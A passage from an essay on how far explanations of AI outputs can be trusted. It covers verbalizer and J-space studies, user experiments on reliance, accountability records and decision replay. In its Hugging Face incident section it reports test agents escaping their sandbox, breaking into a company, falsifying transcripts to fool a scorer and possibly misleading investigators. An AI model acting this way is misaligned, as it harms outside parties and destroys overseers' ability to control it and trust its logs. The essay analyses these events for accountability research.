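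Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA's texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On survey questions, the classifier recovered the model's answer with a score of at least 0.98, and the direction of the influence with at least 0.81 where there was enough data to measure it. But it was barely better than chance at detecting whether the influence had changed the answer. The table compares this result with classifiers that saw only the model's answer or saw the activation.

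| Influence | Answer only | NLA's text | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a described person | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.683 |
| Supposed survey majority | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.859 |

The NLA's text was no more informative than the answer alone. For the supposed majority, the activation clearly held information that the text left out. The texts did much better on another dataset, scoring 0.829 to 0.920, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, and Sood thinks it was simply easier.

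Adding a true sentence about whether the influence had worked helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one. This suggests that training did not reward the verbalizer for including that information. Sood also tested a language model judge by planting a word in every text from a swayed answer and in no others. The judge picked the right text from a pair only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. A different judge or prompt might do better, but many evaluations of NLAs rely on such judges.

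Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar hint test on Qwen3-8B, and neither longer training nor richer input improved the NLA's performance beyond its early level. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. They cite a 2026 experiment in which NLAs and similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Sood's result for the supposed majority suggests the opposite, but the models and influences were different, so both could be right.

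For a refused applicant, an NLA's text might mention both her postcode and the refusal without showing that one led to the other.

### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined which parts of an activation a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the activation pattern that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They call the combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation. The J-space part of activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variation.

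That small part largely determines what the model reports. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the activation pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two patterns, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped everything else, which accounts for about 93% of the patterns' variance, the new item did so in only 5%.

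Much of the model's other processing doesn't depend on the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude read a Spanish passage while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its answer was therefore wrong about the process producing its text.

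The J-space is an approximation, and the basic method covers only single-token concepts. But if the finding holds more widely, a model's own account of an answer may leave out most of the processing behind it, even when the account is accurate about what the model can report. An NLA's verbalizer is a separately trained model and might be able to describe some of that missing processing. Its FVE can't show whether it has done so, or even whether it has captured the J-space part, because an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which is several times more than the J-space accounts for.

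## What people do with explanations

Someone who reads an explanation usually has to decide whether to accept the output. Most tests of faithfulness don't measure whether the explanation helps with that decision. The simulatability test by Mayne and colleagues measures whether explanations help a reader, but its readers were language models. Researchers test whether explanations help people by showing some participants only a model's answer and others the answer with an explanation, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

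### Trust, agreement, accuracy and error detection

These experiments measure several things that are easy to confuse. Trust is how reliable people consider the system, usually measured on a rating scale. Agreement, also called reliance, is how often people follow the model's answer. Accuracy is how often their final decision is correct, and error detection is how often they reject the model's wrong answers. People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong answers.

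If the decision is a simple yes or no,

accuracy = p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

where p is the model's own accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people slightly more willing to accept whatever it answers.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
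|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 56 | 15 | 71 | 71 |
| Answer and explanation | 60 | 19 | 79 | 71 |

People accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones out of every 100, so their agreement with the network rises by 8 points but their decisions are no better. A company that measured only agreement would count this explanation as a success.

Trust can also change without a matching change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in a language model's answers about research papers alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model a little under half a standard deviation less than they did with an ordinary interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

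### Experiments with explanations by language models

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, about either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. For each prediction, participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was correct about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter of the participants saw only this, and the rest also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

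The researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The type of explanation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy, after allowing for the difference between the two tasks. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in agreement with the model, and people who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw none. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which may be why the added agreement did not improve accuracy.

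In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with replies that the researchers had prepared and attributed to a fictional assistant. The answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

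In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used problems that participants probably could not solve. They showed high-school graduates science and mathematics questions from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

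| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

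Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures don't support this for the chain of thought, which increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. They recommend showing arguments on both sides, because the group that saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 7-point difference from the group that saw no explanation is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

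The same study shows that people judge faithfulness poorly. Participants rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful, although a different model had written them after the answers were given, but only 56.5% of the chains of thought, which DeepSeek-R1 had written while working out its answers. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7% were correct.

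Older kinds of explanation gave similar results. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis that found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

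Faithful explanations could still help people. Most of these experiments test explanations that nobody has shown to be faithful. Kim and colleagues, for example, define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, which may differ from why the model gave it.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Kim and colleagues describe two likely causes of over-reliance. The first is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Fluent reasons sound expert, and some people may trust a system simply because it gives reasons. The second is that people don't make the effort to examine the reasons. The first cause can contribute to the second, since someone who already thinks the system is competent has less reason to check it.

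An experiment with visual puzzles fits the first cause. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally an explanation, either written or a heatmap of the image. They could change their answer at each stage.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
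|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy but did not raise their confidence. The explanation then produced a small but statistically significant rise in confidence, even though it did not make their answers more accurate.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations partly replaced checking the evidence. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two documents containing the evidence were one click away. Of the participants who saw only the verdict and the model's stated certainty, 83% opened every document. Of those who also saw a written explanation, 55% to 57% did so, depending on the type of explanation.

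Yet this did no measurable harm. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation did not significantly affect either rate. Warren and colleagues think easy access to the evidence helped people stay critical. In earlier studies, participants had to follow links to outside sources, and only 10% to 28% of them followed the links.

### When checking is easier than solving

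Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a model claims that 8,633 is not prime and explains that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them in seconds. The explanation doesn't need to be faithful, because the multiplication proves the answer however the model arrived at it.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite two earlier papers that support this account. Fok and Weld (2024) argued that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, and Vasconcelos et al. (2023) reported that people verify only when doing so is easy enough.

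The largest benefit in the recent experiments came from a task of this kind. Cohen and colleagues split 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave them ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
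| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question is a short text, so readers can check each step of the explanation against it. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to check. In another of the team's experiments, with 100 people and visual puzzles, none of the additions to the AI's answer improved accuracy significantly.

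The LSAT result needs to be replicated because the groups were small and the reported statistics probably contain a copying error. The paper gives exactly the same test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers. The averages are consistent, since 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% gives 72.5%. Even with the best explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

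An explanation can also help people when it contradicts itself, because they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. People relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. But the model produced the contradictions itself, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

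The layout of an explanation also affects how easily people can check it. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, planted one error in some of the solutions, and asked 50 people to find it. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

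26% of participants preferred the format with a plan and 22% preferred plain steps, a difference of only two people. This is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that people prefer formats that help them less, but it shows that popularity is a poor guide to which format works. Each participant judged each format only once in the error test, so the smaller differences in false alarms could be due to chance.

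Many of the outputs that people most want explained can't be checked this way. If a model predicts that a student will fail and mentions her absences, a reader can confirm the absences but not the prediction. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues could already see those facts, which may be why the explanations added so little. When a model cites an applicant's low income as the reason she won't repay a loan, a loan officer can likewise confirm her income but not the prediction.

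In these cases, an explanation can still expose a bad reason. A radiologist who sees that a diagnosis depends on the laterality marker has grounds to reject it without first working out the right diagnosis. But this works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network actually used. If it isn't, the radiologist may reject a sound diagnosis because the map highlights the marker, or accept an unsound one because the map highlights the lungs.

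### What researchers and practitioners test

Researchers who develop explanation methods seldom test them on people. In *Position*, an ICML paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study.

These figures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers used to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The answers reflect what the papers claimed, not the quality of their tests. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and it may vary by question. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common,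 so the 11% describes machine learning research rather than all research on explanations.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Eight (23.5%) either had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations. To evaluate explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Only 35.3% used a quantitative measure, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

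Most respondents were still satisfied, with 44.1% saying the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% saying they had helped moderately. These answers may be accurate, because a developer looking for bugs can treat an explanation as a hint and test it by other means. But the answers are self-reported, and the experiments show that people can find an explanation helpful even when it doesn't improve their judgement.

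The sample is also too small and too selective to represent the people who use explanations at work. Each respondent accounts for about 3 percentage points, and 70.6% of respondents were academics. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite a 2020 study in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

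## Records of design, testing and operation

An applicant who is refused a loan and can't get a reliable explanation can still ask whether the lender tested the model on people like her, whether it used the version that passed the test, and whether someone entered her income incorrectly. The answers come from accountability records, which are preserved documents and logs that others can check later, and don't require an explanation of the model's output.

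### Three kinds of record

| Record | Typical contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Training data, objective, main choices, list of versions | What did the developer build, and what for? |
| Measurement | Test protocol, results, error rates by group | How well did it work on the cases tested? |
| Operation | Inputs, outputs, model version, settings, actions taken | What happened in this case? |

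*Accountability Capture* (2025) separates records from a system, which describe what it did, from records about it, some of which describe what it should do. An investigator needs both, because many failures show up only when the two are compared. If the design document limits a model to small personal loans and the log shows it refusing a mortgage, the lender has to explain why the model was used outside that limit, however good the model is.

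The records also have to be linked. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll examined this requirement in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), where he uses "traceability" to mean being able to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. For a refused loan, that might mean following the decision to a model version, the version to its test results, and the results to the manager who approved the release. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for similar links, with records of who changed which configuration, on which model version, with whose approval and for which client.

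Deciding what to keep is harder for an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a search engine. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options the agent considered and took, its justifications, and the observed results. It concedes that there may be no provably correct way to decide what is relevant, and that an agent working for several people at once raises privacy problems. A language model's justifications are self-explanations, so the log can prove that the model wrote them but not that they are faithful.

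### Model cards, datasheets and internal audits

Much of the design and measurement record now follows standard formats. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which a dataset's creators answer a fixed list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. An honest datasheet for the COVID-19 X-rays would have shown that the positive and negative images came from different sources, so a developer could have suspected the fault before training anything.

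Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model. A card gives the model's version and developer, its intended uses and the uses to avoid, the training and test data, the performance measures, and the results. It should break the results down by relevant factors, such as a person's age or the type of camera, and include ethical considerations and caveats. If a card for the X-ray networks had reported results for new hospitals separately, it would have shown that the networks performed much worse there, but not that the laterality marker contributed to the loss.

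An internal audit examines a system before release and can stop the release. In 2020, Raji and colleagues set out five stages for such an audit. The auditors define the system's purpose and possible harms, map who is involved in building it, collect documents such as model cards and datasheets, run their own tests, and weigh the results against the risks. The developer employs these auditors, so they can see material that outsiders can't, but they depend on the company they are judging.

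### What a test result says about one applicant

Suppose a model card reports 40 errors in 1,000 test cases. The error rate is 4%, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.04 ± 0.012

or about 2.8% to 5.2%. If the test cases were a random sample of the cases the model will meet, the true error rate probably lies in that range.

Breaking the result down by group can change the picture. In this invented example, most of the test cases come from one group.

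| Group | Cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 27 | 3% | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| B | 100 | 13 | 13% | 6.4% to 19.6% |
| Both | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 2.8% to 5.2% |

An applicant from group B has much better grounds for asking a person to review her case than the overall figure suggests. But neither figure shows why the model refused her. Two models could both have a 4% error rate on the card, one because it scores short credit histories wrongly and the other because it penalises certain postcodes.

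The 4% counts wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, so it isn't the chance that her refusal was a mistake. Lenders also have trouble measuring wrongful refusals, because they find out whether applicants repay only if they make the loan. The test cases are therefore mostly people whom someone once approved.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that evidence from testing should matter more than explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium for mood disorders without knowing why it worked. Theories of how a disease works have often been wrong, so a treatment that fits a plausible theory can still fail. London concluded that hospitals should ask for careful tests of a system's accuracy on its intended task and should not use it for other tasks.

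His argument is strong for a hospital choosing a diagnostic system, because the hospital is deciding for many patients and needs an average. It is weaker for the refused applicant. A patient who takes aspirin wants the pain to stop and can tell whether it has, but the applicant wants to know whether to contest the decision or what to change, and a well-tested error rate doesn't help her with either.

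### Checking that the lender followed its own rule

In the law review article *Accountable algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues looked for a way to check individual decisions. They argued against treating full disclosure of a program's code as the remedy. Disclosure can expose private data or help people cheat, as when tax evaders learn what triggers an audit. Disclosure is also not enough, because few readers can tell from the code what a program will do, and publishing the code doesn't prove that the agency ran it.

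Procedural regularity means that a decision-maker fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. Cryptography can show this without revealing the rule. Before taking any applications, a lender publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the rule and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the rule, but the lender can't later change the rule and still match the code. After refusing an applicant, the lender publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that the committed rule gives a refusal on her data without seeing the rule. A similar commitment can cover random draws, so that an official who runs a lottery can't redraw until a friend wins.

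In a 2016 summary for a legal blog, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, the same group says that reviewers should work out what they need to know about a system and have its designers make that discoverable, even if the rest stays secret. For example, if a hospital encrypts its patient records, a reviewer can be more confident that a break-in won't leak them, without inspecting the whole system.

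Such guarantees are narrow. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) used software to analyse several protocols, including the one from the law review article. They count a protocol as accountable if it identifies every party that causes a security violation by departing from it. A lender that faithfully applies a terrible rule has not departed from the protocol, so it would not be identified. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) made the related objection that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing results across groups, which is a matter for the measurement record.

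In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Kroll later disputed the claim that some systems are beyond understanding. He argued that people can always understand a technology at a higher level, through its design, its goals and what it does, because someone built it for a purpose and made choices and assumptions along the way. He held that organisations make their systems opaque. His argument is a good reply to a lender who says that nobody can be held responsible for a neural network, since the lender chose the data, set the threshold for refusal and decided to use the network. But knowing those choices does not explain an individual output, because one can know them all and still not know which facts about an applicant led to her refusal.

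### Watching behaviour against fixed limits

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argued in a January 2026 column for Mint that regulators should shift from interpretability to observability, which means collecting evidence of what a system does instead of asking for its internal reasoning. Engineers already run complicated plants this way. They set limits that must never be crossed, monitor readings continuously, and step in when a reading goes outside the limits.

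Matthan gives the example of an automated financial agent that hedges a currency. He argues that nobody needs to know why it did so as long as it stays within set risk limits and breaks no money-laundering rules. He adds that when many agents interact, no single agent's explanation could account for the result. He thinks explanations will always be insufficient for systems whose workings nobody fully knows, though he doesn't reject them altogether.

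The proposal suits harms that one can define in advance and detect from outside, such as a trade above a certain size. A lender could set a limit on the gap in refusal rates between two groups, and monitoring would show if its model exceeded it. But monitoring would not identify an individual loan that was wrongly refused, because a wrong refusal looks the same from outside as a right one.

### Replaying and varying an output

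Records can replace explanations, and a good operating record also lets people test explanations. If the lender has kept the exact input, the model version, the settings and the random draws, it can run the decision again and get the same result. Software normally produces its random draws from a starting number called a seed, so saving the seed is enough to recreate them. The lender can then change one thing and see how that affects the result.

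Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.70 probability of refusal, and the software refuses her if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. The recorded number is 0.62, so the software refuses her.

| Application | Probability of refusal | Result with the recorded draw |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.70 | Refused |
| Income £5,000 higher | 0.55 | Approved |
| Debt £1,000 lower | 0.65 | Refused |

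With the higher income, this run would have ended in approval. The lower debt would not have changed the outcome, so an explanation that "her debt made no difference" would be right about this run. It would still be wrong about the model, because the lower debt would have reduced her chance of refusal by 5 points. Without the recorded draw, an investigator could still estimate the probabilities by running the model many times, but could not tell which changes would have reversed the decision she received.

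The same record helps with the other kinds of explanation. An auditor can recalculate SHAP scores only with the model version that made the decision and the background data used as the baseline. To trace the network's internal steps for her refusal, the auditor needs the weights that produced it and the same input text. If the lender has since retrained the model without keeping the old weights, the auditor would be explaining a different network.

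With an agent, one also has to decide what happens to later steps after changing an earlier one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author draft, shows how much this matters with an artificial chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. Step 2 retrieves information, and step 4 acts on it, copying step 2's value 90% of the time and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, while steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. In the recorded run, steps 2 and 4 were both 1, so the outcome was 1. Mahale draws a new random value for one step at a time and calculates the average change in the outcome.

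| Step | Role | Later steps use new draws | Later steps keep recorded draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieves information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts on it | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the later steps are rerun with new random draws, step 1 appears to matter exactly as much as the retrieval, even though it has no effect on the outcome. This happens because the rerun gives step 2 a new random value, which changes the outcome. Reusing the recorded draws removes this error. Someone who saved the agent's actions but not its random draws would have only the misleading column, the one with new draws.

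Even when a step is redrawn, a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that the step did nothing. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses step 2. The outcome is then the average of a 1 and a 0 whichever value step 2 takes, so changing step 2 has no effect on the total. With step 4 held fixed, changing step 2 shifts the outcome by 0.25 on average. A step that always makes the same choice can also give a zero, because drawing again from an unchanged model repeats that choice. Mahale therefore wants any zero reported with how often the new draw changed the step.

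Two sound methods can also identify different causes. Shah's rule looks for the last step at which the outcome could still change. It picked step 4 in all 60 runs of Mahale's chain, but in 52 of those runs, step 2 had the largest effect when measured with recorded draws. The rule finds where the outcome became settled, while the other method finds which step's choice made the difference, so a company that reports "the cause" should state which it means. These results come from a toy example. Mahale published a plan for an experiment on a real system but did not have one to run it on.

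### Where replay fails

Saving the seed does not guarantee an identical run, because the order of additions that Cankaya studied can still vary. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Mahale likewise concludes that the serving system, rather than control of the seed, limits exact replay. A company that wants repeatable decisions also has to record the chip, the software and the number of requests handled at once, or keep them constant.

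An agent's web search will return different results in October than it did in March, so the record has to include what each tool returned. This is enough to repeat the original run, but not always to test a variation of it. If the investigator changes the application and the agent searches for something new, there is no recorded result, so the investigator has to use today's search engine or make up a reply. The recorded random draws also become less useful, because once the text diverges, the 50th draw no longer applies to the choice it originally decided.

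Finally, the model may no longer be available. Companies retire old versions, and a lender that rents a model from another firm may have no copy of its own. Without the model, even a lender with complete logs cannot test what the output would have been if the applicant's income had been higher.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Together, the reports show what records can establish when asking a model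 for its reasons is unreliable.

METR worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had used without permission. It found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It attributed about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts also matched Hugging Face's report that it had cut off the agents' access on July 13. This agreement is valuable because the records come from two companies with different interests.

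To check how complete its records were, METR also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so it thought it had only a little over 90% of what the agents did there. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

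Some of the records were false. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The entries it found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign of larger deception, but it noted that more skilful falsification would be harder to detect. Anyone who relies on an AI agent's logs should therefore check whether the agent could have altered them.

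The logs were also good evidence about people's decisions. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs, and resumed testing on July 7. It did not notice suspicious activity again until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

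Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. One can judge the June 27 decision without knowing why any of the agents acted as they did.

### What rested on the agents' stated reasoning

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be scored and less to steal the answers. Logs of actions can't establish such a motive, so METR relied on the agents' chains of thought. It had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives for each agent.

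| Apparent motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classifications closely.

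Some evidence supports the conclusion. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours, but they kept looking for ways to make those answers seem legitimate. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, but the agents' written reasoning shows a mistaken belief that would explain the otherwise pointless behaviour. METR's 2025 tests with clues add only limited support, because they suggested that models write out complex work, not that they state their motives truthfully. An agent might follow another's lead and then write a sensible purpose for doing so.

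GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for analysing the transcripts because it was one of the two models under investigation. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on the model. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported made-up differences between two datasets. METR found that the agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcripts they were reading, and could not rule out that they had deliberately misled METR.

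METR found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to hide from people rather than from automatic checks, but cautioned that its searches could have missed stronger cases. It didn't know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12. It thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages on the board, but couldn't rule it out, because the agents had gained wide access to the system by July 19 and OpenAI didn't make the copy until July 20.

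Rerunning the agents might have answered some of this. For example, investigators could have told an agent truthfully how the scorer worked and checked whether it still joined the attack. But METR couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for this, but it ruled out the most direct test of the agents' stated motives. Even with access to the model, a full replay would have required recreating the hundreds of other agents that each agent was responding to.

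### Records kept by the party under scrutiny

OpenAI supplied almost all the records that METR used, set the dates to investigate, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, of which six closely followed ones METR had published earlier and one was requested by OpenAI. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stated that the report disclosed any redaction important to its conclusions. But METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR's remit did not include assessing whether OpenAI had handled the warnings well. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings of its own investigation.

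A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and asked for full editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants more than it got, and proposes that outside researchers also examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower investigations could first establish the basic facts.

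Commitments offer partial protection even without an investigator. If a company regularly sends an outside body a short code calculated from its logs, it can't secretly rewrite them after an incident. But the code only shows that entries haven't changed since it was calculated, so a false entry, such as the ones the agents made, would still get a valid code. Separate records kept by others, such as Hugging Face's in this case, protect better against false entries. A refused applicant can keep a copy of her application for the same reason.

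### Records as paperwork

A company can also fill in every form without changing anything. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that technical standards define traceability ambitiously. One definition is the degree to which each element of a piece of software establishes its reason for existing. The resulting record includes the stated reason but no assessment of whether it is a good one. Similarly, a lender can report a 13% error rate for group B in the correct box of a model card and still release the model.

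The best reply is to decide the consequences of a record before anyone knows what it will contain. If the lender writes down beforehand that it won't release a model with an error rate above 8% in any group, the 13% becomes a reason to withhold the model as well as something to disclose. Someone must also have the authority to enforce the limit. OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27 and investigated it, so a lack of records didn't cause the failure. The kind of fixed limit Matthan proposes, under which such an alert automatically stops the test, would have ruled out the advice to continue, but it would probably also have stopped many harmless tests.

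Records are also harder to treat as a formality if outsiders can use them to repeat the work. An auditor with the test cases and the model can check the 4% figure in an afternoon, but can't check a statement that the lender "takes fairness seriously".

### A refused applicant still has no reason

For the applicant, the main objection to these records is that they may all be in order and still not explain why the model refused her. A lender could show her its datasheet, its error rates and a proof that it applied the same rule to everyone, and she would know no more about what to change.

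Sometimes the operating record is all the applicant needs, because it reveals a plain mistake. The log might show an income of £3,000 where she had written £30,000, a default that belongs to someone with a similar name, or a model version that the lender had already withdrawn. Any of these is enough to get the decision corrected, and nobody has to interpret the network. No attribution method would have identified them as errors. In the first case, SHAP would have shown only that a low income counted against her.

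If a lender refuses an application and the inputs were correct, the applicant needs an explanation, and the lender's records can help check it. If the lender kept the model, its settings and the random draws, it can rerun her application with £5,000 more income and tell her the result. If it recorded only the refusal, it can still give her a convincing reason, but neither of them can check whether it is true.

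## Legal duties to give reasons and to keep records

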